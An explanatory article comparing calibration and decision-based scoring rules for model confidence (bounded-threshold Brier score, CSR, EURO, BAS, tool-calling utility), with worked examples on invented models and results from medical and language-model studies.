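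| Well-calibrated model | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Assume all have the disease | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Highly specific test | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Severely underestimating model | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| Assume none have the disease | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

The highly sensitive test catches most cases but raises many false alarms. It has the highest net benefit at 5% but one of the worst Brier scores, because most of the thresholds in the Brier score penalise false alarms heavily. The bounded score ranks it first. The bounded ranking matches net benefit at 5%, except that assuming everyone has the disease ranks below the highly specific test. That strategy does well at 5% but has no net benefit at 20%, and the bounded score takes both ends of the range into account.

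The last row also confirms the factor of two. A fifth of the patients have the disease, and assuming that no one has it misses all of them. Each miss incurs a loss of $1-c$, which averages 0.875 for thresholds between 5% and 20%, so the mean regret is $0.2\times0.875=0.175$, half of the 0.35 in the table.

### Proper but not strictly proper

At any threshold, the user makes the best decision if the reported confidence is on the same side of the threshold as the true probability. Reporting the true probability meets this condition at every threshold, so no other report can have a lower expected loss at any threshold or in any average over thresholds. The bounded-threshold Brier score is therefore proper.

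The clipped score isn't strictly proper, because some dishonest reports do as well as the honest one. With limits of 0.9 and 1, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.6 can report anything from 0 to 0.9 and expect the same score, since all of those reports lead to rejection at every threshold in the range. When the forecaster's belief lies between the limits, only the honest report has the best expected score. Flores and colleagues prove both facts for clipped versions of any strictly proper score. Developers therefore have no reason to misreport, but they also have no reason to make confidences below 0.9 accurate, so anyone who uses those confidences needs another score.

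Clipping can reward exaggerated forecasts, depending on how it is done. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language-model agents to forecast events, considers a logarithmic score with a floor. The ordinary logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, and higher is better. Because this score is infinitely bad when the probability is zero, the floored version treats any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. *AlphaBet* shows that the floored score isn't proper. For example, a forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.9995 should report 1. If the event happens, reporting 1 scores better than reporting 0.9995, and if it doesn't, the floor makes the two scores equal. Clipping the forecast itself to between 0.001 and 0.999 before scoring removes this incentive, because both reports become 0.999.

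Flores and colleagues also give a bounded-threshold log loss, which spreads its weight evenly over the log-odds $\ell=\log\frac{c}{1-c}$ instead of over $c$. With the usual minus signs, which their printed theorem lacks, it is

$$\frac{1}{\ell_b-\ell_a}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{1-|y-\mathrm{clip}(y)|}{1-|y-\mathrm{clip}(s)|}\right],$$

where $\ell_a$ and $\ell_b$ are the log-odds of the two limits. This equals the mean regret without a factor of two. The upper limit must be below 1, because the log-odds of 1 are infinite.

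### The two models again

For thresholds from 0.9 to 1, clipping turns all of model A's confidences except 0.95 into 0.9. Among its 1,000 answers there are then 560 right and 240 wrong at 0.9, and 160 right and 40 wrong at 0.95. The squared errors add up to

$$560(0.01)+240(0.81)+160(0.0025)+40(0.9025)=236.5.$$

Subtracting the second term of the formula, $280\times0.81=226.8$ for the wrong answers, leaves 9.7. Dividing by the 1,000 answers and by the range's width of 0.1 gives a score of 0.097. The same calculation gives 0.064 for B.

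The table also splits each score into two parts. One part, miscalibration, is how much the score would fall if a developer replaced each confidence with the true accuracy at that confidence level.

| Model | Bounded-threshold Brier score, 0.9 to 1 | Part due to miscalibration | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.097 | 0.025 | 0.072 |
| A after lowering | 0.072 | 0 | 0.072 |
| B | 0.064 | 0 | 0.064 |
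| B after lowering | 0.069 | 0.005 | 0.064 |

Lowering the confidence from 0.95 to 0.89 improves A's score and worsens B's, which matches the effect on the user. The answers remain in the calculation at their new confidence, and the score reflects the decisions that change at thresholds between 0.9 and 0.95. For thresholds from 0.9 to 0.99, the bounded-threshold log loss also improves for A, from 0.037 to 0.029, and worsens for B, from 0.026 to 0.027.

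B's overconfidence at 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75 adds nothing to the miscalibration part, because correcting it wouldn't change any decision at these thresholds. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this.

### A breast-cancer example

Flores and colleagues tested their scores on a real decision that has no agreed threshold. Doctors can prescribe the drug tamoxifen to women at high risk of breast cancer, but guidelines differ on how high the risk must be. An older standard sets the threshold at 1.66%, many publications use 2%, and the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends 3%. Flores and colleagues therefore averaged over thresholds from 1.66% to 3%.

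Flores and colleagues compared four models on data from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium. Two were logistic regressions from earlier work, one of which used breast density as a predictor. The other two used XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. They modified one of the XGBoost models to use an internal decision threshold of 2% during training.

| Measure | Logistic, no density | Logistic, with density | XGBoost | XGBoost, 2% threshold |
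|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC (higher is better) | 0.601 | 0.606 | 0.574 | 0.591 |
| Brier score | 0.0263 | 0.0263 | 0.0263 | 0.0415 |
| Log loss | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.155 | 0.193 |
| Bounded-threshold log loss | 0.0153 | 0.0153 | 0.0153 | 0.0123 |
| Bounded-threshold Brier score | 0.000662 | 0.000662 | 0.000662 | 0.000545 |

The modified model is clearly the worst by the ordinary Brier score and log loss, and the best by both bounded scores. Its regret rises steeply at high thresholds, which dominate the ordinary scores but are not used in decisions about tamoxifen. Flores and colleagues report that it remains the best when the limits change moderately.

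The size of the bounded scores suggests that Flores and colleagues did not divide them by the width of the range. Dividing 0.000662 by that width, 0.0134, and halving the result gives a mean regret of about 0.025 per patient. Dividing the log loss of 0.0153 by the width in log-odds, about 0.61, also gives 0.025. For the modified model, both calculations give about 0.020, an improvement of about a fifth on either score.

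This example shows that restricting the thresholds can reverse a ranking, and that the effect can be large enough to matter. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens, because Flores and colleagues trained the winning model specifically for decisions near 2% and then evaluated it on a range around 2%. That made a reversal more likely than it would be for models built without a threshold in mind. The other three models tie on both bounded scores at the published precision.

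### Calibration and discrimination in one number

Model B's restricted calibration error above 0.9 is 0, but its bounded-threshold Brier score is 0.064. The difference comes from discrimination, or how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones. B gives 500 correct answers confidences below 0.9, and the Brier score penalizes rejecting them.

This is a drawback for a developer deciding whether to recalibrate, who needs the miscalibration part on its own, but not for a user choosing between models, who cares about the total cost whatever its source. Flores and colleagues isolate the miscalibration part by fitting isotonic regression to the test predictions and measuring how much the score falls. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) plots the same split, with one curve for the model's cost at each threshold and another for its cost at the best possible cut-off.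 The gap between the curves is widest at the thresholds that miscalibration affects most.

Even so, the miscalibration part can't replace the total as a target, because only the total is proper. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.72 would reduce the miscalibration part to 0 for A.

Some of the remainder is avoidable, but not by recalibration. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this part the grouping regret. For example, B's 200 answers at 0.75, which are right 65% of the time, might consist of 100 that are right 95% of the time and 100 that are right 35% of the time. A user with a threshold of 0.9 should accept the first hundred, but can't identify them because all 200 have the same confidence. Recalibration would give them all a confidence of 0.65, so only a model with better information could separate the two groups.

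The remainder also makes a language model's score depend on the accuracy of its own answers, which differ from another model's. This problem doesn't arise in medicine, because patients have the same outcomes whichever model predicts them. After the developers lower the top confidences, the user with a threshold of 0.9 sends every answer to review with either model, but A scores 0.072 and B 0.069 because more of A's rejected answers are right. A model would even get a perfect score if it deliberately answered every question wrongly with a confidence of 0.

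One remedy is to subtract the score each model would get if the user sent everything to review. The difference is 0.025 for A and −0.005 for B before the change, and 0 for both afterwards. A positive difference means that using the model's confidence is worse than reviewing everything. Another option is to score a language model's answers with explicit rewards and penalties.

### Equal weight between the limits

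The bounded-threshold Brier score treats all thresholds within its limits as equally important. Flores and colleagues defend this as the simplest choice for an evaluator who knows only the limits. Clinicians can usually say which thresholds would be too low or too high, but find it much harder to describe how thresholds are distributed between those limits.

Others have proposed weights that peak at one threshold and fall off gradually. Flores and colleagues mention David Hand's 2009 proposal, which concentrates the weight on thresholds near 0.5, and a 2024 proposal by Zhu and colleagues, which centres it on a value chosen by an expert. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) evaluates the confidence of AI agents with the Brier score, log loss and a score whose weight peaks at a threshold of 0.25. Smooth weights avoid a sudden cut at the limits, but the evaluator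 has to justify the shape of the whole curve.

Equal weight also implies an assumption about users' thresholds. With limits of 0.9 and 1, half the weight falls on thresholds above 0.95, where a wrong acceptance is more than 19 times as bad as a wrong rejection. The log-loss version with limits of 0.9 and 0.99 puts half its weight above about 0.97, which corresponds to a ratio of about 30 to 1. Neither weighting matches users whose thresholds cluster just above 0.9. A user with a single known threshold doesn't need an average, and Flores and colleagues recommend net benefit in that case.

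Averaging over users also requires a decision about whose losses count for more. Making the two error costs add up to 1 changes no individual's decisions, but it does affect the average, because it gives every user the same total. Net benefit uses a different scale. Flores and colleagues show that

$$\mathrm{NB}(c)=\pi-\frac{R(c)}{1-c},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of positive cases and $R(c)$ is the regret. Dividing by $1-c$ gives regret at a threshold of 0.99 ten times the weight of the same regret at 0.9. An average of net benefit over several thresholds could therefore rank models differently from the bounded-threshold Brier score, even with the same limits. Flores and colleagues prefer their scale for patients who agree on how bad it is to miss a disease but disagree on how bad the treatment is. They acknowledge that the score loses its clear interpretation if the harm from a missed case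 also varies.

The choice of threshold range can decide which model ranks higher. B beats A for thresholds from 0.9 to 1, but A beats B for thresholds from 0.5 to 0.6 (0.303 against 0.316, where lower is better). A developer could therefore still advertise the range that favours its model, as with restricted calibration error, although dishonestly changing the model's confidences would no longer help.

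The score assumes that users take confidence at face value and apply a threshold equal to their own cost ratio, but cautious users might not. Rothblum and Yona consider a doctor whose threshold is 5% and a patient with a predicted risk of 4%. If the doctor suspects that the model may be miscalibrated, treating the patient can be the safer choice, because failing to treat a sick patient is much worse than treating a healthy one. Rothblum and Yona calculate the threshold that minimises the worst possible regret for a given amount of miscalibration. This threshold differs from the usual one when one error is much worse than the other. An evaluator who expects users to adjust their thresholds this way would need to score the resulting decisions.

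## Weighting errors by confidence or cost instead of cutting the range

An evaluator who restricts the range of thresholds has to choose two limits, and leaves out any user whose threshold falls just outside them. Some researchers prefer to keep the whole confidence scale and weight some errors more heavily. The weight can depend on how confident the model was when it was wrong, or on how much harm the resulting decision caused.

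### The Calibrated Size Ratio

Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, object that a gap of 0.05 counts the same in ECE at every confidence. At a confidence of 0.55, a calibrated model is wrong 45% of the time, and a gap of 0.05 raises this to 50%. At 0.95, the same gap doubles the error rate from 5% to 10%. They propose measuring errors relative to the error rate that the confidence implies. Their Calibrated Size Ratio (CSR) is

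$$\mathrm{CSR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{wrong}}\frac{1}{1-p_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the confidence of answer $i$ and $n$ is the number of all answers, right and wrong. A wrong answer counts as 2 at a confidence of 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. Right answers add nothing to the sum.

A calibrated model scores about 1. Among its answers with confidence $p$, a share $1-p$ is wrong, and each wrong answer counts as $1/(1-p)$, so the average at that confidence is $(1-p)\times\frac{1}{1-p}=1$. This holds at every confidence, so the average over all answers is also 1. Overconfidence raises the score above 1, and underconfidence lowers it below 1.

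Model A is calibrated at four of its five levels, each of which adds 0.2. At 0.95 its error rate is 0.20, four times the implied 0.05, so that level adds 0.8 and the total is 1.6. Model B's error rates at 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75 are 1.22, 1.29 and 1.40 times the implied rates, which gives a total of 1.18. CSR therefore ranks B ahead of A without the evaluator having to choose an interval. This reverses their order by ECE and is the right order for the user with a threshold of 0.9.

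CSR gets its name from one way of reading the number: A's errors are what one would expect from a calibrated data set 1.6 times as large. Its weights match the losses of someone who bets on every answer at the odds its confidence implies, for example staking 19 to win 1 at a confidence of 0.95. This person's average loss per answer is exactly CSR minus 1, so 0.6 with A and 0.18 with B. A user with a fixed threshold has different losses, because accepting a wrong answer causes the same loss at a confidence of 0.91 as at 0.99.

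The ratio also varies by chance. For a calibrated model, an answer with confidence $p$ adds $1/(1-p)$ with probability $1-p$ and 0 otherwise, so its contribution has variance $p/(1-p)$. The standard deviation of CSR is therefore $\sqrt{v/n}$, where $v$ is the average of $p/(1-p)$ over the $n$ answers. It is 0.078 for both A and B, which puts A 7.7 standard deviations above 1 and B 2.3. Martin-Maroto and colleagues convert this distance into a "risk probability", which is about 99% for B. This is the chance that a calibrated model would have scored lower than B did, not the chance that B is overconfident.

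### Tiny ECE, enormous ratio

Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove that, for $n$ answers, ECE can be below $1/n$ while CSR is arbitrarily large. They give one wrong answer a confidence of $1-\delta$ and all the others confidences that almost exactly match the accuracy in their bins. A single answer can add at most about $1/n$ to ECE, but this one adds $1/(n\delta)$ to CSR, which grows without limit as $\delta$ shrinks. With 1,000 answers and $\delta$ equal to one millionth, ECE is below 0.001 and CSR is at least 1,000.

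They also tested CSR on synthetic data. They drew confidences from ten distributions and generated right and wrong answers under eight patterns, one of them perfect calibration, with 100 runs for each combination. Under the overconfident patterns, CSR was more than one standard deviation above 1 in nearly every run for most distributions. It detected overconfidence least often when the confidences clustered near 0 and 1 and the overconfidence was mild, passing one standard deviation in 68 of 100 runs and three in 30. In a separate set of 3,000 runs with perfect calibration, CSR gave false alarms at one standard deviation in about 10% of runs, fewer than the 16% that a normal distribution predicts. At three standard deviations, it gave false alarms in 0.7% of runs with 100 answers, more than the predicted 0.13%.

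The results are more pronounced on real data. Martin-Maroto and colleagues trained XGBoost classifiers on fifteen data sets and compared the classifiers' original confidences with two recalibrated versions.

| Confidences | Average CSR | Data sets more than 1 standard deviation above 1 | More than 3 above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.12 | 6 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| After isotonic regression | 326,167 | 11 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
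| After Platt scaling | 0.90 | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

On a data set about adult incomes, isotonic regression reduced ECE from 0.030 to 0.012 and improved the Brier score from 0.107 to 0.092, but CSR rose from 0.95 to 33,202. This happened because isotonic regression has a known fault. If every calibration case in the top group is right, it gives that group a confidence of exactly 1, and any later error there makes CSR infinite. Martin-Maroto and colleagues capped confidences at $1-10^{-8}$ to avoid dividing by zero.

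The cap largely determines the size of these ratios. In the diabetes data, CSR rose from 1.24 to 649,352, the value one wrong answer at the cap produces in a test set of 154 cases. With a cap of 0.9999, the same predictions would have given a ratio of about 66. A user with a threshold of 0.9 loses 0.9 on that wrong answer, the same as on any other wrong answer they accept.

The finding is therefore compatible with the theorems supporting isotonic regression, which apply to users with bounded losses. A confidence of 1 is dangerous mainly for someone who takes it literally and stakes everything on the answer. Developers can guard against this by capping confidences at a level their data support.

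### Errors that cancel

CSR is an average that overconfidence raises and underconfidence lowers, so a model with both can score 1. Suppose half of a model's answers have a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.85, and the other half have a confidence of 0.8 and an accuracy of 0.9. The error rate is 1.5 times what the confidence implies in the first half and 0.5 times in the second, so CSR is exactly 1, although ECE is 0.075. A user with a threshold of 0.9 would accept the less accurate half and reject the more accurate one. Model C has the largest ECE of the three invented models, 0.08, but a CSR of only 1.07.

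A perfect forecaster doesn't score 1 either. If it gives right answers a confidence just below 1 and wrong answers a confidence of 0, each wrong answer counts as 1 and CSR equals the share of wrong answers. Martin-Maroto and colleagues interpret this as underconfidence about the wrong answers, but few users would object to low confidence in wrong answers.

They pair CSR with a second score, because a model can have a CSR of 1 and still give every answer the same confidence. Confidence-weighted accuracy is the sum of the confidences of the right answers divided by the sum of all confidences. It equals accuracy when all confidences are equal and exceeds it when right answers tend to have higher confidence. A scores 0.739 with an accuracy of 0.72, and B scores 0.725 with an accuracy of 0.69. B's confidences therefore add more information, but A still scores higher because it answers more questions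 correctly. Halving every confidence would leave the score unchanged, so it can't detect overconfidence. On the fifteen data sets, the score was 0.876 with the original confidences, 0.879 after Platt scaling and 0.884 after isotonic regression.

### EURO

Other scores take their weights from the user's costs. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, propose "expected utility renormalized by the oracle", or EURO. For a user with threshold $c$ and error costs of $c$ and $1-c$ as before, EURO is the share of the possible error costs that the user avoids by following the model's confidence:

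$$\mathrm{EURO}(c)=\frac{(1-c)\,N_{\text{right, accepted}}+c\,N_{\text{wrong, rejected}}}{(1-c)\,N_{\text{right}}+c\,N_{\text{wrong}}}.$$

It is 1 if every decision is correct and 0 if every decision is wrong.

Subramani and colleagues illustrate the problem with ECE by imagining a model that is right half the time and assigns a confidence of 0.75 to every right answer and 0.25 to every wrong one. Its ECE is 0.25 for every user, but a user with a threshold of 0.5 makes no mistakes with it, while a user with a threshold of 0.9 accepts no answers. A model that is also right half the time but always reports 0.5 has a better ECE of 0.

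The example slightly understates the value of ECE, which correctly counts the model's underconfidence as error, since answers at 0.75 are always right. This underconfidence is why the cautious user gets no benefit from the model, and recalibration would fix it.

The model has a EURO score of 1.0 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.9 at a threshold of 0.9. The model is useless to this user, but the second score is high because the penalty for wrongly rejecting an answer is so small. Sending every answer to review would also score 0.9. EURO scores at high thresholds therefore need to be compared with the score for reviewing everything. At a threshold of 0.9, model A scores 0.72, but reviewing all of its answers would score 0.78, so using its confidence does harm. Model B's confidence is helpful, since it scores 0.83, compared with 0.80 for reviewing everything.

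Subramani and colleagues average EURO over all thresholds to cover many users. The model that always reports 0.5 then scores 0.75, and the one that reports 0.75 and 0.25 scores 0.94. When exactly half of the answers are right, as here, the average is 1 minus the Brier score. Otherwise, the weight on each threshold depends on the share of right answers, so the average suits comparisons between ways of measuring confidence in the same answers, which is what Subramani and colleagues designed it for. They also report averages over the lowest, middle and highest third of the thresholds, which restricts the thresholds much as the bounded-threshold Brier score does.

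Their experiments compared several sources of confidence for six openly available language models. The ACUTE method trains a classifier on a model's internal activations to predict whether the model's answer is right. The table compares the version of ACUTE for the later layers with the answer's raw and recalibrated probabilities. Smooth ECE is a variant of ECE that replaces the bins with a smooth curve.

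| Task | Confidence | Smooth ECE | EURO, all thresholds | EURO, highest third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Raw | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| | Recalibrated | 0.07 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| | ACUTE | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Tool calls | Raw | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| | Recalibrated | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| | ACUTE | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Summaries of papers | Raw | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| | Recalibrated | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
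| | ACUTE | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.92 |

On tool calls, recalibration gave lower calibration error than ACUTE, but ACUTE's confidences were more useful. Subramani and colleagues explain that recalibration squeezed the confidences into a narrow range around the model's overall accuracy, which leaves users little to base a decision on. On the summaries, all three methods, even the poorly calibrated raw probability, scored 0.92 at high thresholds, probably because rejecting almost every summary already scores well there.

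### Expected tool-calling utility

A year earlier, Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *MICE for CATs*, had proposed a simpler score for language models that act by calling tools, such as a search service or a command line. A mistaken call may only return the wrong tennis player's statistics, or it may delete all the user's files. In their expected tool-calling utility, a correct call earns 1 point, making no call earns 0 and a mistaken call incurs a penalty that depends on the risk. Penalties of 9, 1 and 1/9 give confidence thresholds of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for making a call.

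With these rewards, the score equals net benefit in decision curve analysis, so never calling a tool scores 0 at every threshold, which gives a fixed reference point that EURO lacks.

Subramani and colleagues tested three Llama models on 750 requests involving 50 tools. Two standard recalibration methods reduced smooth ECE from 0.18–0.31 to 0.03–0.05. But at the 0.9 threshold, both methods had a utility of 0.000 with every model, no better than never calling a tool. The raw probabilities did much worse, losing 1.53 points per request with the smallest model. A classifier that also used the models' intermediate layers did significantly better than the recalibrated probabilities at the 0.5 threshold with all three models, and at the 0.9 threshold with two.

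In their experiments, Subramani and colleagues used one penalty for all mistaken calls at a given risk level. They acknowledge that the right penalty often depends on the tool and its inputs, and that a more careful user would set it separately for each kind of call.

### The Behavioral Alignment Score

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, use the same rewards for a model that may answer or abstain, and average the result over all thresholds from 0 to 1. If the confidence is $s$, the user accepts the answer at every threshold $t$ up to $s$. A right answer therefore earns $s$ in total, and a wrong one earns

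$$-\int_0^s\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt=s+\ln(1-s).$$

The Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) is the average score over all answers, and higher is better. A wrong answer scores −0.19 at a confidence of 0.5, −1.40 at 0.9 and −3.62 at 0.99. BAS is in effect the area under the expected tool-calling utility curve, an area that Subramani and colleagues had approximated with 999 thresholds in *MICE for CATs*.

Unlike CSR, BAS is strictly proper for any true probability $p$ below 1. The expected score of a report $s$ is $s+(1-p)\ln(1-s)$. Its slope is $1-\frac{1-p}{1-s}$, which is positive when $s$ is below $p$ and negative when $s$ is above it, so the expected score is highest at $s=p$. Wu and colleagues prove the same for weighted versions if every part of the scale has some weight.

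BAS and log loss both contain the term $\ln(1-s)$ for wrong answers, but log loss also has an unbounded penalty for underconfidence in right answers. Wu and colleagues compare two models that each give one right and one wrong answer. The first has a confidence of 0.999 in both answers, and the second has 0.001 in both. Log loss is 3.45 for each model, but BAS is −2.45 for the first and 0.0005 for the second, because hardly any user would act on the second model's answers and abstaining carries no penalty.

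The difference between the two scores may matter little in practice. Wu and colleagues tested twelve language models on mathematics, medical and factual questions and found that BAS was highly correlated with log loss. The models were overconfident far more often than underconfident, so errors made with near-certain confidence dominated both scores.

On the factual questions, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same ECE (68.1% and 68.8%) and similar accuracy (about 19% and 20%), but Llama's BAS was −2.97 and Mistral's was −1.26. Llama had given more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 1. All twelve models had a negative BAS on these questions, so a user with a randomly chosen threshold would have done better on average by ignoring the models.

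Isotonic regression raised Llama's score to 0.02, a large improvement but barely better than never answering, which scores 0. Most of the recalibrated confidences were correctly too low for users to act on the answers.

Wu and colleagues also tried weights that grow with the threshold, for safety-critical uses. On the mathematics problems, GPT-4o's score fell from −5.06 with equal weights to −13.61 with weights proportional to the square of the threshold. The three models they compared this way kept the same order on all three benchmarks.

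BAS is also sensitive to single errors, though less so than CSR. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which uses BAS to evaluate language-model agents, warns that one wrong result with near-certain confidence can dominate the score. Wu and colleagues cap confidence at 0.9999, so no single answer can score below −8.21. A wrong answer at that confidence counts as 10,000 in CSR.

### Compared with a hard interval

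These scores avoid an arbitrary jump at the edge of an interval. A calibration score restricted to confidences of at least 0.9 leaves out a wrong answer at 0.899 but includes one at 0.901. In CSR, these errors count as 9.9 and 10.1. EURO and expected tool-calling utility also jump at a user's threshold, but only by the actual change in that user's costs.

Weighting errors also keeps every case in the calculation, so a developer can't hide answers by lowering the model's confidence in them. The table repeats the earlier test, which replaces every confidence of 0.95 with 0.89. This change helps the user with a threshold of 0.9 if the model is A but harms that user if it is B.

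| Score | A | A after lowering | B | B after lowering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSR (1 is best) | 1.60 | 1.16 | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| EURO at 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Expected tool-calling utility at 0.9 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| BAS | 0.359 | 0.378 | 0.384 | 0.380 |

The three decision-based scores improve for A and worsen for B, as they should. CSR improves for both, in B's case because new underconfidence at the top of the range offsets overconfidence lower down. A score that keeps all the cases can therefore still be gamed if errors can cancel.

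Weights that aren't derived from a decision can reward overconfidence. *Trust, or Don't Predict* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues, 2025) defines confidence-weighted selective accuracy, which drops answers below a confidence threshold and gives the rest a weight that rises from 0 at the threshold to 1 at full confidence. It adds the weights of right answers and subtracts those of wrong ones. This removes the jump in the score at the threshold, but a forecaster who believes an answer has a 60% chance of being right gets the best expected score by reporting 100%. The results of Martin-Maroto and colleagues include a case of this kind, in which isotonic regression on breast-cancer data worsened both ECE (from 0.025 to 0.045) and the Brier score (from 0.027 to 0.043) but raised confidence-weighted selective accuracy from 0.90 to 0.94.

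These methods avoid a hard interval, but someone has to justify their weights or costs. BAS, like an average of net benefit, gives extra weight to regret at the highest thresholds, which may not suit a user who never needs 99% certainty. EURO and expected tool-calling utility need a threshold or a table of costs, and a developer who doesn't know who the customers will be has neither.

The results are also harder to interpret. A normalised restricted error is a gap in percentage points, but a CSR of 1.6 can't be converted into one. Model A has a CSR of 1.6 because it gave 30 more wrong answers than expected at a confidence of 0.95. An otherwise calibrated model would have the same CSR with one extra wrong answer in 1,000, given at a confidence of about 0.998.

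## Do restricted and whole-range scores rank models differently?

Whether model A or model B counts as better calibrated depends on the score. The table lists the results from the earlier sections. Higher is better for EURO, expected tool-calling utility and BAS; 1 is best for CSR; and lower is better for the rest.

| Score | A | B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-range ECE | 0.03 | 0.06 | A |
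| Cutoff Calibration Error | 0.03 | 0.06 | A |
| Restricted error below 0.9, normalised | 0 | 0.075 | A |
| Bounded-threshold Brier score, 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.303 | 0.316 | A |
| Restricted error at 0.9 or higher, normalised | 0.15 | 0 | B |
| Restricted error at 0.9 or higher, unnormalised | 0.03 | 0 | B |
| Bounded-threshold Brier score, 0.9 to 1 | 0.097 | 0.064 | B |
| Utility calibration error, threshold 0.9 | 0.027 | 0.006 | B |
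| EURO at 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.83 | B |
| Expected tool-calling utility at 0.9 | −0.20 | 0.10 | B |
| Maximum calibration error | 0.15 | 0.10 | B |
| Brier score | 0.1945 | 0.1855 | B |
| CSR | 1.60 | 1.18 | B |
| BAS | 0.359 | 0.384 | B |

The last four scores also rank B first, even though they cover the whole scale, so restricting the range is only one way to get that order. ECE ranks A first because it weights each gap by the number of predictions in it, and B's gaps affect three times as many predictions as A's. A and B are invented, so they show only that a reversal is possible. The likelihood of a reversal for real models depends largely on how many of their predictions fall in the interval of interest.

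### ECE as an average of two errors

Martin-Maroto and colleagues write ECE in a form that makes the dependence easy to see. With $y_i$ for the outcome and $p_i$ for the confidence, as in the Brier score, it is

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\frac1n\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Bigl|\sum_{i\in B_m}(y_i-p_i)\Bigr|.$$

Each bin adds its own amount to the total, whatever happens in the other bins. Suppose that every bin lies either entirely inside the interval $I$ or entirely outside it, and let $q=n_I/n$ be the share of predictions inside. Grouping the bins and dividing each group by its own number of predictions gives

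$$\mathrm{ECE}=q\,\mathrm{RCE}_{\mathrm{norm}}(I)+(1-q)\,\mathrm{RCE}_{\mathrm{norm}}(\text{outside }I).$$

ECE is therefore a weighted average of the normalised errors inside and outside the interval. The table applies this to A, B and three more invented models, using the interval from 0.9 to 1.

| Model | Share of predictions inside | Error inside | Error outside | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0.15 | 0 | 0.03 |
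| B | 20% | 0 | 0.075 | 0.06 |
| D | 90% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.065 |
| E | 90% | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.059 |
| F | 50% | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

Model D makes 90% of its predictions inside the interval, so its ECE of 0.065 is close to its restricted error of 0.05, even though its error outside the interval is four times as large. Models A and B make 80% of their predictions outside the interval, and ECE ranks them in the opposite order from restricted error.

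If two models have the same share $q$ of predictions inside the intervals, ECE and restricted error rank them differently when one model has lower error inside, the other has lower error outside, and the outside difference times $1-q$ exceeds the inside difference times $q$. The errors of A and B differ by 0.15 inside and 0.075 outside. With the same errors but more than a third of the predictions inside, ECE would rank B first, as restricted error does.

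Having a large share of predictions inside the interval makes reversals less likely but doesn't rule them out. Model D has a lower restricted error than model E but a higher ECE, because the two are almost equally well calibrated inside the interval and differ greatly outside it. Model F is better calibrated than D both inside and outside the interval, but its ECE is much worse because half of its predictions are in the range where both models are badly calibrated, compared with a tenth of D's.

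As with Cutoff Calibration Error, dividing by $q$ gives an upper limit on the normalised restricted error, in this case $\mathrm{ECE}/q$. For D this limit is 0.072, which is close to the true value. For B it is 0.30, but the true value is 0.

The identity requires bins that end at the edges of the interval. Splitting a bin can increase ECE but never reduce it. Suppose 100 answers have a confidence of 0.88 and 93 of them are right, while another 100 have a confidence of 0.92 and 87 are right. With the usual 15 bins, all 200 fall in the same bin, where their errors cancel and add nothing to ECE. If the evaluator splits the bin at 0.9, each group has a gap of 0.05 between confidence and accuracy.

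The identity also fails if the evaluator chooses new bins for each subset. Kirchenbauer and colleagues did this with mammogram patches grouped as malignant, benign or background. All six calibration methods reduced the error over all patches, but most increased it when each group was scored alone. They warn that separate binning makes such results hard to relate to each other. The group scores also don't measure calibration in the usual sense, because the groups were selected by true label.

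### Where language models' confidence lies

Researchers have made opposite complaints about which predictions dominate ECE. *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (2021) repeats an argument that ECE is biased towards bins with many examples, and describes it as less informative for safety-critical work. The paper also reports an average calibration error, which weights every bin equally. Equal weighting makes no difference for A and B, because their bins are equally full. In most classifiers the full bins are at high confidence, but Lane points out that in object detection, large numbers of noisy low-confidence predictions can distort a calibration score.

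Both complaints can be right, since each describes a different distribution of confidence. ECE also depends on the size of the gaps between confidence and accuracy. If 90% of a model's predictions had a gap of 0.02 and the other 10% had a gap of 0.20, the smaller group would contribute slightly more to ECE (0.020 against 0.018).

Language models usually give high confidences. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, seven models graded students' answers to science questions. Among the confidences that the models stated or that came from token probabilities, 86% were above 0.8 and 0.62% were below 0.2. The paper also used agreement among five sampled grades as a measure of confidence, and all five agreed in 89.5% of cases, giving a confidence of 1.0. For a typical model in this study, ECE should therefore be close to the restricted error for an interval that starts at 0.8.

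An interval that starts at 0.9 could give a very different result. The models stated their confidence as a whole number from 1 to 10, and the paper converted each number $c$ to $(c-1)/9$. A stated 9 became 0.889, so only a 10 would fall in the interval. The interval would leave out the values used most by GPT-OSS-120B, the best-calibrated model by ECE, whose confidences clustered between 0.7 and 0.9.

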